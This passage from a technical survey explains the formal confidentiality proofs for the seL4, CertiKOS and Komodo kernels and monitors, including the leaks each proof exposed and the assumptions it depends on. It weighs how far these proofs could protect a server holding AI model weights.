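Refinement preserves this form of nonleakage, so the 2009 correctness proof extends the theorem, with the same four premises, to the 8,830 lines of C that made up the kernel in 2013.

Earlier projects had proved less. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time operating system, also has a machine-checked information-flow proof, but Murray and colleagues point out that it covers a hand-written model, which only a careful informal argument connects to the code. A programming error, or a later code change that nobody carried over to the model, could make the proof irrelevant. With seL4, the proof checker reads the C code itself, so a change that breaks the proof shows up when someone runs the checker again.

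### The leaks that the proof exposed

*Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, September 2012) reported a confidentiality proof for about 98% of seL4. The missing parts were scheduling and interrupt handling, for which the property could not be proved without changing the kernel. For scheduling, the developers added the scheduler with fixed slices. Apart from one minor edit that simplified verification, this was the only change to the C code that the 2013 proof required.

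Another group of possible leaks came from details missing from the specification. In several places, the specification left open a choice that the C code made using data in the kernel's own memory, and programs could observe the result. Each of these places blocked the proof, because the definition of secrecy allows no open choices that a program can observe. The team added the missing data to the specification so that it determined the choice, then repaired the correctness and integrity proofs to match. Some choices are still open, such as how the kernel assigns certain hardware identifiers to address spaces, but the proof guarantees that programs never observe them.

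For the remaining leaks, the team restricted how people may configure the system:

- **Object deletion.** seL4 destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it. What happens on a deletion therefore depends on whether another domain still holds a capability to the same object. The developers had not explicitly considered this as a leak before the proof. The solution is for the initial program to put a copy of every cross-domain capability in a container that no domain can reach, so that no domain ever deletes the last one. As a result, channels between domains are permanent.
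- **Interrupt delivery.** The kernel doesn't isolate one domain's interrupts from another's. Rather than rewrite this code, the team required every interrupt except the timer's to stay off. Device drivers then have to keep checking their devices for new data.
- **Synchronous messages.** The sender of such a message waits until the receiver is ready, so a receiver can signal back by making it wait. The developers knew this beforehand. The rules for computing the policy treat the connection as a flow in both directions, which excludes it wherever the policy allows only one. The proof still had to show that no third domain learns anything from the exchange.

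Most of the confidentiality problems found during the proof are therefore still in the kernel, and the configuration keeps them from doing harm. If someone builds a server on seL4 and turns on device interrupts, or lets two domains exchange synchronous messages to simplify a driver, the server runs the verified code but the theorem does not cover it.

The team knew about one leak and left it open. The kernel turns interrupts off while it works, so a domain can make a system call just before its time slice ends and delay the start of the next one. The length of the delay can carry information. Murray and colleagues suggest refusing system calls near the end of a slice, but they thought the right trade-off with performance depends on the deployment.

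The proofs missed another leak because the verification did not cover most of the mechanism behind it. Until recently, seL4 left a thread's values in the floating-point unit, the part of the processor that handles fractional numbers, and saved them only when another thread tried to use the unit and needed its own values loaded. Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic (2024), in *FPU Context Switching*, explain that a thread could use the unit and detect whether this extra work took place, which revealed whether the previous domain had used it. Since November 2025, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), the kernel has cleared this state at every domain switch, along with the similar state it keeps for virtual processors.

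### The assumptions

Murray and colleagues list what they assumed, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current version. In addition to the four premises, which a configuration has to satisfy, the proof assumes the following about the machine and the unverified code:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. The proof takes them to be correct.
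- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into its initial state.
- **Hardware.** The processor behaves as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Caches and the TLB.** The TLB is the processor's store of recent address translations. The proof assumes that the kernel manages both correctly and that they don't affect its behaviour.
- **The kernel's own view of memory.** Address translation also affects the kernel while it runs. The team proved conditions under which this causes no trouble, but the proof assistant doesn't check that the list of conditions is complete.
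- **DMA.** No device reads or writes main memory on its own, or else every device that can do so behaves properly.
- **External devices.** Domains don't communicate through a device outside the model.
- **Storage channels only.** The proof doesn't cover timing. It also lets every domain know the schedule and observe the passage of time.

The proof assumes that its hardware model is complete. Murray and colleagues describe a new processor with extra registers that the kernel neither reads nor clears. Domains could pass data through these registers, and the proof might still succeed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) records a later, related fault, in which the kernel did not switch a register properly on some verified Arm configurations.

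Murray and colleagues consider the exclusion of DMA the strongest restriction on how people can use the kernel. A device with DMA can overwrite any memory, including the kernel's. According to the seL4 Foundation, the driver for such a device "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to carry over. A driver for a device without DMA can't overwrite memory this way, because the kernel confines it like any other program. On a weight server, the GPU copies the weights by DMA and the network card uses DMA for every request, so both devices and their drivers would become part of the trusted computing base.

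The configuration premises are easier to deal with. For 32-bit Arm, researchers have proved that an initial program sets up the system to match a written description of the domains and their capabilities. Similar work for 64-bit Arm has begun.

Unlike the other assumptions, the one about channels is known to be false. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that real hardware has channels that its model omits. Researchers are working on extending such proofs to timing.

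### What holds on which processor

The 2013 theorem covered 32-bit Arm. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit RISC-V in December 2021. Proofcraft announced the proof for 64-bit Arm on 21 August 2026, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* confirms it. Several of the Foundation's status pages predate that announcement and still list the 64-bit Arm proof as unfinished.

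| Single-core configuration | C code follows the specification | Confidentiality | Proof reaches the binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x86-64 | Yes | No | No |

The 64-bit Arm result matters most for servers. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, this configuration includes the floating-point unit and the processor's support for virtual machines. The 32-bit Arm and RISC-V configurations with confidentiality proofs include neither. However, the Arm machines in the Foundation's *Supported platforms* are embedded chips and development boards, such as the Raspberry Pi and NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, not data-centre processors.

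On x86-64, which most servers use, the proof shows that the C code follows its specification, but nobody has proved that the specification enforces confidentiality. The verified configuration also leaves out VT-x (Intel's support for virtual machines) and VT-d (Intel's IOMMU). The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* lists no project to prove confidentiality for x86-64 or to verify an IOMMU. Neutrality, a company that joined the Foundation in 2026, is building a cloud hosting platform on seL4 and plans to extend the correctness proof for that platform.

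An IOMMU would be the natural way to relax the proof's DMA assumption, and Murray and colleagues proposed it in 2013, but as of 2026 no verified configuration on any processor includes one. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, unverified kernels can use an IOMMU to restrict DMA, so that DMA devices can be used with untrusted drivers. Support on Intel machines was limited in 2025, when the Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* listed only two chipsets on which developers had tested it. The same document warns against giving a device to an untrusted virtual machine, because the virtual machine could use the device to trigger arbitrary interrupts.

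The version of seL4 in which one kernel runs on all cores is unverified. The seL4 Foundation doesn't expect it to satisfy noninterference, and the Foundation doesn't support combining it with the domain scheduler, on which the theorem depends. The planned alternative is a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own part of the memory. This is closer to the existing proofs because each copy still works like a kernel on a single core. The Foundation plans to finish this verification project in the third quarter of 2028. The cores would still share caches and memory hardware, which a proof about storage channels doesn't cover.

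For 32-bit Arm and RISC-V, the guarantee also covers the compiled machine code. After an ordinary compiler translates the kernel, a separate set of automatic tools proves that the machine code behaves as the correctness proof assumes the C code does. The tools check the output of one compilation rather than the compiler itself, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the guarantee unnoticed. The 64-bit Arm and x86-64 versions lack this check, so their compiler and linker must still be trusted.

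## How does the CertiKOS proof carry secrecy from C code to assembly?

The seL4 proof assumes that the kernel's hand-written assembly is correct. The secrecy proof for CertiKOS, a research kernel from Yale, covers that kernel's assembly as well as its C code. *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (Costanzo, Shao and Gu, 2016) proves secrecy for a specification of the system calls and carries the result down to a model of x86 assembly. It does this with a correctness proof that has one extra condition. If two states look the same to a process in the specification, the corresponding states in the code must also look the same to that process. The theorem covers a small single-core kernel whose processes cannot send each other messages.

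### Where a secrecy proof can get lost

The mCertiKOS kernel has about 3,000 lines of C and 354 lines of assembly. The assembly does things that C cannot express, such as saving one process's registers and loading another's. A secrecy proof for the assembly has to refer to registers, which don't exist in the formal model of C, so it can't be combined directly with a proof about the C code.

Splitting a call into smaller steps causes another problem. Suppose a function sets a to x + y and adds 2 to b, where Alice may see a, x and y, and only Bob may see b. A programmer could add a pointless first line that copies b into a, and the next line would overwrite a. The whole call reveals nothing to Alice, but after the first line her variable contains Bob's secret. An unwinding proof checks each step separately, so it would reject this harmless code.

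Code can also leave a secret in a place that the correctness proof does not cover. The specification of a swap function might require x and y to exchange values while z stays the same. The usual code copies x into z, y into x, and z into y. This code passes if the correctness proof compares only x and y, but if x is secret and z is visible, it has leaked x. The refinement paradox does not cause this leak, because the specification allows only one result.

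### Observation functions

To deal with these problems, Costanzo and colleagues define a separate observation function for each layer of the system. Oₗ(σ) is what process l can observe in state σ. It serves the same purpose as view(u, s) in the unwinding conditions, but it can return any value computed from the state.

For example, suppose Alice may learn only whether a, x and y are odd or even, and nothing about b. Here is the function from before, without the pointless line, run from two different states:

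| | a | x | y | b | What Alice observes of a, x, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, before | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | even, odd, even |
| First run, after | 7 | 3 | 4 | 12 | odd, odd, even |
| Second run, before | 2 | 5 | 8 | 77 | even, odd, even |
| Second run, after | 13 | 5 | 8 | 79 | odd, odd, even |

The two runs look the same to Alice before and after the call. This holds for all numbers, because whether x + y is odd depends only on whether x and y are odd. If the function set a to x + b instead, a would be 13 in the first run and 82 in the second, and Alice would learn something about b.

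The general condition is that for all states and all possible steps σ₁ → σ₁′ and σ₂ → σ₂′:

if Oₗ(σ₁) = Oₗ(σ₂), then Oₗ(σ₁′) = Oₗ(σ₂′)

An observation function can also describe a deliberate release of information. If Alice's observation is the average of x and y, the policy lets her learn the average but not x or y themselves. Costanzo and colleagues suggest this for a company that wants to publish its average salary.

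In principle, such a policy could restrict a weight server's release gate, which intransitive noninterference leaves unrestricted. The Network's observation would be the model's answers to all possible requests, since any request might come later. The server could then reveal how the model behaves but nothing else about the weights. Nobody has proved this for a real server, and I expect the guarantee would be weaker than it seems.

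If no two sets of weights give the same answers to all requests, those answers determine the weights, so a gate that sent out the weights would still satisfy the policy. Noninterference does not depend on how hard it would be to work out the weights from the answers.

### From the system calls down to the assembly

mCertiKOS has 32 layers. The bottom layer models the hardware, and the top layer provides the system calls. Each layer in between offers a set of functions, each with a specification, and implements them in C or assembly on top of the layer below. CompCertX, an extension of the verified C compiler CompCert, translates the C functions into assembly and comes with a proof that the translation preserves their behaviour. All the functions are then in one language, and the proofs about them can be joined.

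The correctness proof for each layer is a simulation. It uses a relation R(σ, s), which holds when state s of the code represents state σ of the specification. Whenever the specification takes a step, the code must be able to reach a state that represents the result. Costanzo and colleagues add a condition about secrecy. For a specification M and code m, and for all their states:

if O(M, l, σ₁) = O(M, l, σ₂), R(σ₁, s₁) and R(σ₂, s₂), then O(m, l, s₁) = O(m, l, s₂)

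Here O(M, l, σ) is what process l observes in state σ of M. The swap function fails this test. Its relation R ignores z, so two states that look alike in the specification can correspond to code states with different values of z.

At the bottom layer, the theorem compares whole runs instead of single steps, so it doesn't matter if a register briefly holds a secret. What a process observes there is its output buffer, a record of everything it has printed. The theorem has these premises:

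- Every step of the top-level specification satisfies the single-step condition for process l.
- A simulation with the added condition connects the specification to the bottom layer.
- The bottom layer is deterministic, and l's output buffer never loses anything already in it.

If two starting states of the bottom layer represent top-level states that look alike to l, the theorem guarantees that l's entire output is the same in both runs. Comparing output is enough to detect leaks within the model because l can run any program that the model can represent. If a program could learn a secret, it could also print it, and the outputs would differ.

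### What the theorem covers

Each process is its own domain. A process can check how much of its memory quota is left, start a child process, print, and yield the processor to another process. The proof also covers memory reads and writes, and the page-fault handler, which supplies a page of memory when a process uses an address that doesn't have one yet. Costanzo and colleagues disabled all explicit communication between processes. The kernel has no preemption, so a process keeps the processor until it yields or runs out of memory quota.

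According to the observation function, a process can see:

- its registers while it runs, and their saved values
- the contents of its virtual memory, but never the physical addresses behind them
- its output buffer, remaining quota and number of children
- whether it has started and whether it is running

Yielding was the hardest call to verify. While another process runs, the registers belong to that process, so the machine may execute different instructions next from two states that look the same to l. One run might return to l at the next step while the other doesn't, which breaks the single-step condition. Costanzo and colleagues therefore added, above the top layer, a specification that contains only l's turns. In it, a yield is a single step that returns to l immediately, however long the other processes ran. The proof then shows that l's view matches between the two runs when l gives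 up the processor, while others run, and when l resumes.

### The leaks and the redesigns

The proof led to one major change in the kernel. When a process started a child, mCertiKOS gave the child the lowest unused process identifier and returned that number to the parent. Suppose Alice starts a child and gets 5, yields, then starts another and gets 8. She can infer that other processes started two children in the meantime. Two processes could use these identifiers to communicate.

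In the new version, each process has its own range of identifiers. If a process may have at most m children, process i numbers its next child i × m + c + 1, where c is the number of children it already has. With m = 3, the children of process 1 get 4, 5 and 6, and those of process 2 get 7, 8 and 9, so neither process can affect the other's numbers.

Another leak was in the assembly code. On x86, the register CR2 holds the address that caused the last page fault, and the kernel did not save or clear it when switching processes. The next process could call the page-fault handler without causing a fault itself and learn something about the address that caused the previous process's fault. This is a real case of the forgotten status register in the one-bit server. One line of assembly that sets CR2 to zero fixed the leak. A proof about the C code alone could easily have missed it, which supports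 the argument for verifying assembly.

Memory allocation posed a subtler problem because all processes get their pages from one shared pool, so a failed request might reveal how much memory others use. The quotas prevent this only because the unused quotas of all processes never add up to more than the number of free pages, which the team had to prove. If the pool is empty, every process has used up its quota, so a request fails because of the caller's own quota, which the caller can already see.

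The pool also hands out the first free page, so a page's physical address depends on what other processes have allocated. The page-fault handler has to put this address in a register while it works, just as Bob's secret passes through Alice's variable in the example. The proof shows that by the time the handler finishes, the address no longer appears in anything the process can observe.

A last difficulty came from pages that appear at two virtual addresses. If two addresses share a page in one run but have separate pages with equal contents in the other, the runs look alike until the process writes to one of the addresses. The team excluded this case by proving that the kernel never maps a page twice. That also rules out shared memory, which a weight server would probably want for passing data to its gate.

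### The assumptions

The theorem is about a model of x86 assembly, and Costanzo and colleagues don't claim that the model matches a real processor. One of several gaps they identify is that the model lacks some instructions, including RDTSC, which reads a counter that increases with every clock cycle. A process can use RDTSC to measure how long others ran, but a program containing it isn't valid in the model. They propose using a processor setting that makes RDTSC trap into the kernel.

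The model also leaves the effect of some instructions undefined in certain situations, and the theorem doesn't apply to a program that reaches one of those situations. Applying the theorem to a real machine therefore requires assuming that user programs never reach one. Costanzo and colleagues call this "quite a heavyweight assumption", because user programs are arbitrary, unverified code. The assumption would be even harder to justify on a weight server, where the attacker may choose the program.

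The proof starts after boot, assumes that the bootloader has initialised the kernel properly, and largely leaves out devices. The output buffer stands for a screen or a network channel and never exists in memory. Yale University's *Compositional Resource-Adaptive Certified System Software* (2018), a report to the project's US military funders, lists the lack of physical devices, interrupt controllers and drivers as a limitation that later work set out to remove. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which verifies a different kernel, reports that even the later multicore model of CertiKOS omits DMA. CertiKOS therefore has the same problem with DMA as seL4.

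The CertiKOS proof reaches further down than seL4's for hand-written assembly, but seL4's reaches further for C code on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V because its guarantee there extends to the machine code. The CertiKOS theorem stops at assembly, which an unverified tool turns into machine code.

The other difference is in communication, where seL4 is much closer to what a weight server needs. Its theorem allows the channels that the policy lists, whereas the 2016 CertiKOS theorem allows none, so a gate could not receive anything from the process that holds the weights. Costanzo and colleagues had already begun to relax this restriction with a newer version that lets processes with identifiers up to some number k communicate freely. The theorem then protects secrets only from processes with higher identifiers. That could keep the weights secret from a logging tool with a high identifier, but the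 Weights, Gate and Network processes would all need low identifiers, and the theorem would not rule out the Weights process bypassing the gate.

### The multicore kernel

*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) presented a later kernel, mC2, which has 6,500 lines of C and assembly and runs on multicore x86 machines. Multiple cores can run kernel code at the same time, each locking only the data it needs. mC2 can also act as a hypervisor, and the team ran three Linux systems on it in an unmanned ground vehicle.

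This kernel has a proof of functional correctness but none of confidentiality. In *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019) report proving that the code follows its specification and that every system call eventually returns. They credit the security proof to the earlier single-core work. In 2025, Sun and colleagues still wrote that the refinement proof for CertiKOS with communication between processes does not address security, and said they might apply their own method to that system.

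The single-core theorem doesn't carry over directly to mC2. mC2 has calls for sending and receiving messages, and it lets processes share pages, which the single-core proof ruled out. Several cores also make it possible to observe a call before it finishes. For their multicore proof in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) developed a new kind of layer designed not to hide leaks.

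### Isolation in time

The work on timing returned to the single-core kernel. In *Virtual Timeline*, Liu, Rieg and colleagues (2020) added preemption, which lets a timer interrupt a running process, and extended the secrecy proof to cover it. The timer may interrupt a process in one run and not in the other, so they had to prove that an interrupted process resumes exactly where it stopped. While proving this, they found that the old specification of the process switch left the contents of some registers undefined, including the floating-point registers. The 2016 theorem was still correct, but they called it "less meaningful".

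Their scheduler gives each task a priority and a budget of time slots per period. A high-priority task can use its whole budget or stop early, and this changes when the tasks below it run. But if the budgets pass a test beforehand, every task still gets all its slots in every period, so a task that can't see a clock can't tell what the others did. A task can check how much processor time it has used, because the kernel keeps a separate count for each task.

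The guarantee depends on processes having no clock. Liu and colleagues forbid communication between tasks, access to global time, and devices that reveal time. Their example of such a device is a network card, because packets may carry timestamps and even their arrival rate gives a good idea of how much time has passed. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through shared hardware such as caches. A weight server answers requests over a network, so at least one of its processes would have a clock.

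*Compositional Virtual Timelines* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) proved isolation for a scheduler that changes the priorities of whole groups of tasks as deadlines approach. Budgets alone don't prevent leaks in systems with such groups, because one group can signal to another by changing the order in which the other's tasks run. *Partition-Oblivious Real-Time Hierarchical Scheduling* (Yoon and Shao) describes this leak and a remedy, Blinder, which keeps the order within each group fixed. Blinder too works only if the tasks have no physical source of time.

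## How did Komodo prove that enclaves keep secrets from a hostile operating system?

seL4 and CertiKOS protect programs from each other, but every program has to trust the kernel. That is little help to a weight server that runs Linux, whose kernel has millions of lines of unverified code. Komodo, a research monitor from 2017, takes the operating system out of the trusted computing base. It runs programs that hold secrets as enclaves on an Arm processor. Its developers proved that the operating system cannot learn an enclave's data through the monitor, except for a few values that the enclave releases. The proof covers the monitor's assembly code. It doesn't cover what the enclave's own program sends out, or side channels, which are leaks through by-products of a computation, such as its timing or its traces in a cache.

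### The operating system as the attacker

An operating system normally decides which program gets which memory and when each one runs. Komodo leaves both jobs to the operating system, even though it treats that system as hostile. The monitor only checks each request and refuses those that would break the enclaves' isolation. The monitor can therefore stay small, with no scheduler, device drivers or message passing between programs.

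*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and any hypervisor, and who may also have their own enclave. Such an attacker can refuse to run an enclave, so MIT's lecture notes on Komodo, *Secure enclaves*, list availability as a non-goal. An attacker could take a weight server offline, but that would not reveal the weights.

Komodo's threat model has two variants. In the weaker one, physical attacks on memory are out of scope, and the hardware only needs a filter that keeps the operating system and devices out of the enclaves' memory. In the stronger one, the attacker can read any memory chip outside the processor package, for instance by listening on the memory bus, so the hardware must encrypt the enclaves' memory or keep it on the processor chip. Komodo could not use Intel's encryption engine because only Intel's own enclaves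 could access it. AMD had proposed an engine that privileged software could configure, but it did not detect tampering with the encrypted data.

Komodo's proof is the same in both variants because it assumes that memory is isolated. The choice of variant matters a great deal for weights, because a GPU's memory lies outside the CPU package. The stronger attacker could read plaintext weights there unless the GPU had its own protection.

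### The case for enclaves in software

Komodo's design is based on SGX, Intel's enclave technology. SGX encrypts a region of main memory and adds processor instructions that create, change and run enclaves there. The operating system chooses which pages each enclave gets, and the processor records each page's owner, permissions and address in a table that software cannot access.

These instructions are complicated. The one that adds a page to an enclave, for example, has to check that the page is free and that the enclave is in the right state, then update two data structures while guarding against simultaneous changes by other cores. Ferraiuolo and colleagues compare the whole mechanism to a microkernel in complexity. Much of it is apparently microcode, a program stored inside the processor that outsiders cannot inspect. Intel had published proofs about models of SGX, but Ferraiuolo and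 colleagues saw no formal connection between those models and the actual processors, in which Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability.

Hardware is also slow to change. In October 2014, Intel specified a second version of SGX that let enclaves gain memory while running. Three years later, Intel had not announced a processor that supported this version. Komodo's developers added a comparable feature to their monitor, including the proofs, in about six person-months.

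*Komodo* therefore proposed dividing the work differently between hardware and software. The hardware would provide isolated memory, a protected mode for the monitor and a key for attestation. Verified software would do the rest, replacing reliance on the "folklore intuition that hardware is more secure than software". *Sanctorum*, which describes an enclave monitor for RISC-V processors, also argues for privileged software that people can replace or patch.

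If SGX's checks are mostly a program, moving them into the processor hides the program without making it correct. That would weaken the case for RAND's advice to build critical security assumptions into hardware. The advice still holds for physical attacks, because no monitor can encrypt a memory bus by itself.

Implementing enclaves in software did not make Komodo slow. Entering an enclave and returning took 738 processor cycles on Komodo, compared with about 7,100 on SGX. The comparison is rough, because the SGX machine had a faster clock and encrypted its memory.

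### An enclave's life

The prototype uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the machine into a normal world and a secure world. The operating system runs in the normal world, and the monitor and enclaves run in the secure world. There, the monitor has full privileges, while enclaves have only the privileges of an ordinary program.

The monitor keeps a database of all secure pages, with each page's type and the enclave it belongs to. The operating system can make 12 different calls to the monitor, and enclaves can make seven. The table shows the steps from an enclave's creation to its removal.

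| Stage | Calls | What the monitor checks or does | What the operating system sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | InitAddrspace | Checks that the two pages offered are free and different | Whether the call succeeded |
| Loading | InitL2PTable, MapSecure, MapInsecure, InitThread | Checks that new secure pages are free, that the address is unused, and that ordinary pages really are ordinary | The starting contents and layout, which it chose itself |
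| Finalising | Finalise | Fixes the layout and the measurement, and allows the enclave to run | That the enclave is ready |
| Entry | Enter | Checks that the thread is idle, loads the enclave's page table, clears leftover registers | The parameters it passed in |
| Interruption | none | Saves the registers in a secure page and marks the thread as suspended | That an interrupt occurred |
| Resumption | Resume | Checks that the thread is suspended, restores its registers | That the enclave is running again |
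| Exit | Exit (from the enclave) | Returns control without saving the enclave's registers | The return value |
| Removal | Stop, Remove | Prevents further execution, then frees the pages, the address-space page last | Which pages are free again |

During loading, the operating system supplies the contents of every page from ordinary memory, so an enclave can't contain a secret when it starts. A weight server's program could start this way, but the owner of the decryption key would have to provide it later, after checking that the operating system had loaded the right program.

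This check relies on the measurement, a hash (a short fingerprint) that the monitor computes from the calls the operating system makes while building the enclave. The hash covers the address, permissions and starting contents of each secure page, and the point where each thread begins. The operating system can build the enclave wrongly, but doing so changes the hash.

A running enclave can ask the monitor for an attestation, which combines the measurement with 32 bytes of the enclave's choice under a secret key. The enclave can use those bytes to vouch for an encryption key, so that others can send the enclave secrets that the operating system cannot read. In the prototype, only another enclave on the same machine could verify an attestation. Ferraiuolo and colleagues planned to have a special trusted enclave handle remote attestation, but had not yet built it. A remote owner of model weights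 therefore could not have used the prototype to decide whether to send an enclave the key that decrypts them.

The developers first wrote an unverified version in about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly, and they got two of the checks in the table wrong, even though the checks look easy. InitAddrspace checked that both pages were free but not that they were different, so the operating system could pass the same page twice. The check on ordinary pages excluded secure pages but did not exclude the monitor's own memory. The developers found the first fault when a proof failed and the second while writing down how the processor's memory works.

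An enclave can also grow while it runs. The operating system gives it spare pages, and the enclave decides whether to use them for data or for page tables. If the operating system tries to take a page back and the call fails, the failure reveals that the enclave is using the page, but not whether it holds data or a page table.

### The confidentiality and integrity theorems

The developers wrote a specification of the monitor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the assembly code follows it. They also proved two security theorems about the specification, so those theorems hold for the code too. Dafny passes most of the detailed reasoning to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that automatically decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied).

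Both theorems compare two runs, as the unwinding conditions do. A state is a pair (s, d), where s is the machine state and d is the page database. The expression (s₁, d₁) ≈ (s₂, d₂) means the two states look the same to a given observer.

If the observer is an enclave, two states look the same when:

- the same pages are free, and the same pages belong to the observer
- the observer's own pages have identical contents
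- every other page has the same type, and other enclaves' page tables are identical

Komodo's confidentiality theorem assumes an adversary who controls both the operating system and a malicious enclave. Two states look the same to this adversary if they look the same to the malicious enclave and agree on all ordinary memory and on all registers except the monitor's. The secrets are the contents of other enclaves' data pages and saved registers, which may differ between the two states.

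Let handler(s, d, s′, d′) mean that the monitor, on receiving a call in state (s, d), may return to the operating system in state (s′, d′). The theorem then has the form:

if (s₁, d₁) ≈ (s₂, d₂), handler(s₁, d₁, s₁′, d₁′) and handler(s₂, d₂, s₂′, d₂′), then (s₁′, d₁′) ≈ (s₂′, d₂′)

Suppose two runs are identical except that the enclave holds a different decryption key in each. After any call, the operating system must find the same values in its registers and in ordinary memory in both runs. The runs therefore look the same to the operating system before the next call, as they did before the first, so the result extends to any number of calls.

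If the operating system calls Enter, a single step covers everything the enclave does until control returns, including any calls it makes to the monitor. Ferraiuolo and colleagues could ignore the states in between because an attacker on the same core can observe the machine's state only while its own code is running. The operating system may also read ordinary memory from other cores during the step, so the machine model forbids the monitor from writing to ordinary memory.

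The integrity theorem has the same form, but its observer is the enclave that needs protection. It guarantees that the enclave's contents after a call depend only on what was already visible to the enclave, not on hidden data belonging to the operating system or other enclaves.

Komodo's integrity theorem is weaker than it sounds. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues point out in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* that it would allow a monitor call that overwrites the enclave's memory with zeros, because the enclave would still look the same in both runs. Komodo has no such call, but only because its functional specification rules it out.

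Nelson and colleagues also conclude that Komodo's property is closer to nonleakage, the variant proved for seL4, than to the original noninterference. Komodo's property does not hide that an enclave ran, which is reasonable because the operating system decides when enclaves run.

### The values an enclave may release

Taken literally, the confidentiality theorem is false for any useful enclave, because a return value usually depends on the enclave's data. The developers therefore proved a relaxed version, with four axioms that permit specific releases. An enclave may reveal:

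- that it has exited, and its return value
- the type of exception or interrupt that stopped it
- which spare pages it has started to use and which data pages it has given up

Each axiom applies only at certain moments. When an enclave calls the monitor, for example, register R0 contains the number of the call, and one axiom releases that number. The axiom doesn't apply when an interrupt stops the enclave, since R0 might then contain part of a secret.

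Axioms of this kind need checking by hand, because a proof can still succeed when an axiom allows too much to be released. Lampson (2020), in *Lecture 21 Notes*, counts them as part of the trusted computing base. Nelson and colleagues add that when some steps are exempted, the checks on single steps no longer imply the kind of guarantee that Rushby defined for whole runs. The alternative is an intransitive policy that lists the permitted releases, as in seL4 and in a later, automatically verified port of Komodo.

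An enclave communicates with the outside world through shared pages of ordinary memory, which the operating system can read. In the model, an enclave's writes to these pages are unpredictable but don't depend on its secrets. Real programs may not behave this way, and the developers say they don't aim to prove that enclaves use Komodo correctly. *Cerisier* (2026), which presents a method for verifying programs that rely on attestation, cites this omission as a difference from its own work.

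For a weight server, this assumption leaves out the most important part of the problem. The model's answers would have to leave through a shared page, and the theorem, like intransitive noninterference, does not limit what the release gate writes there.

### Enclave code that could do anything

The program inside an enclave may be malicious, and the theorems place no restriction on the instructions it executes. The proof represents a run of an enclave by a set of unknown functions, one for each part of the state that the run may change. Those parts are the registers available to ordinary programs and the pages that the enclave's page table allows it to write. Modelling every instruction would have made the trusted specification much longer.

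Each function takes as input everything the enclave can see when it starts and an arbitrary number that stands for anything unpredictable. The functions could be anything, but they are the same in both runs, so if the observer's enclave gets the same inputs in both, it does the same thing in both. The hard part was proving that the inputs match, which means that the monitor never gives an enclave a register or page whose contents depend on someone else's secrets.

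The CertiKOS proof assumes that user programs never reach a situation its machine model leaves undefined. Komodo's method largely avoids this assumption, but it covers only the parts of the processor in its own machine model, which omits the floating-point and vector registers. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about data that an enclave leaves in those registers. This matters because on seL4 the floating-point unit revealed whether the previous domain had used it, and because an enclave running an AI model on the CPU would do most of its arithmetic in these registers.

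### Leaks through page faults

SGX leaves the page tables under the operating system's control, so the operating system can learn which pages an enclave uses. It can remove access to a page, and when the enclave next uses that page, the processor reports a page fault to the operating system. If a program uses one page when a bit of its key is 0 and another when the bit is 1, the sequence of faults reveals the key.

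Xu, Cui and Peinado introduced this kind of attack in *Controlled-Channel Attacks*. Shinde, Chua and colleagues (2015), in *Preventing Your Faults from Telling Your Secrets*, tried it on encryption routines from two widely used libraries, OpenSSL and Libgcrypt. It revealed 27% of the secret bits on average, and all of them in some cases. *Telling Your Secrets without Page Faults* showed that suppressing page faults is not enough, because the operating system can also observe other side effects of address translation. Orenbach, Baumann and Silberstein (2020) reported in *Autarky* that SGX still had no general and practical defence.

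Komodo keeps an enclave's page tables in secure memory, and the operating system can't change them once the enclave is finalized, so it can't cause a fault. If the enclave faults through its own error, the monitor stops the thread and returns an error code with the type of exception. The faulting address must not reach the operating system, because the proof requires the adversary's registers to match in both runs and no axiom allows an address to be released.

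Ferraiuolo and colleagues admit that Komodo has this protection "merely by virtue of the fact" that it has no demand paging, the technique of moving pages between memory and disk as a program needs them. Everything an enclave uses therefore has to fit in secure memory at once, which for a large model could mean terabytes. The researchers hoped to let enclaves manage their own paging later, without exposing faults to the operating system.

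The operating system can also interrupt an enclave any number of times and measure what happens between interruptions. Schulze, Holz and Freiling (2026), in *CCX*, describe a newer SGX feature, AEX-Notify, that runs a handler inside the enclave after each interruption so that the enclave can take countermeasures. Komodo restores an interrupted thread without notifying it, and its proof does not cover timing attacks.

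### The assumptions

Both theorems depend on the following:

- The processor is correct and behaves as the model describes. The model covers 25 instructions of 32-bit Arm and omits caches and devices.
- The hardware isolates the secure memory from the operating system and from devices. If physical attacks are in scope, it also encrypts this memory or keeps it on the processor chip.
- A hardware root of trust vouches for the monitor, so that an outsider can tell the real one from an imitation.
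- A secure source of random numbers exists. The monitor's attestation key comes from it.
- The bootloader, which is unverified, loads the monitor and sets up its memory correctly.
- Dafny, Z3, the assembler and the linker work correctly, and so does a 650-line printer that writes out the verified code as text for the assembler. The developers wrote the monitor in a language called Vale, but its tool needs no trust because Dafny checks everything it produces.
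- The monitor and all enclaves run on a single core.
- Nobody uses general side channels, such as the cache. Enclave programs have to protect themselves against these.

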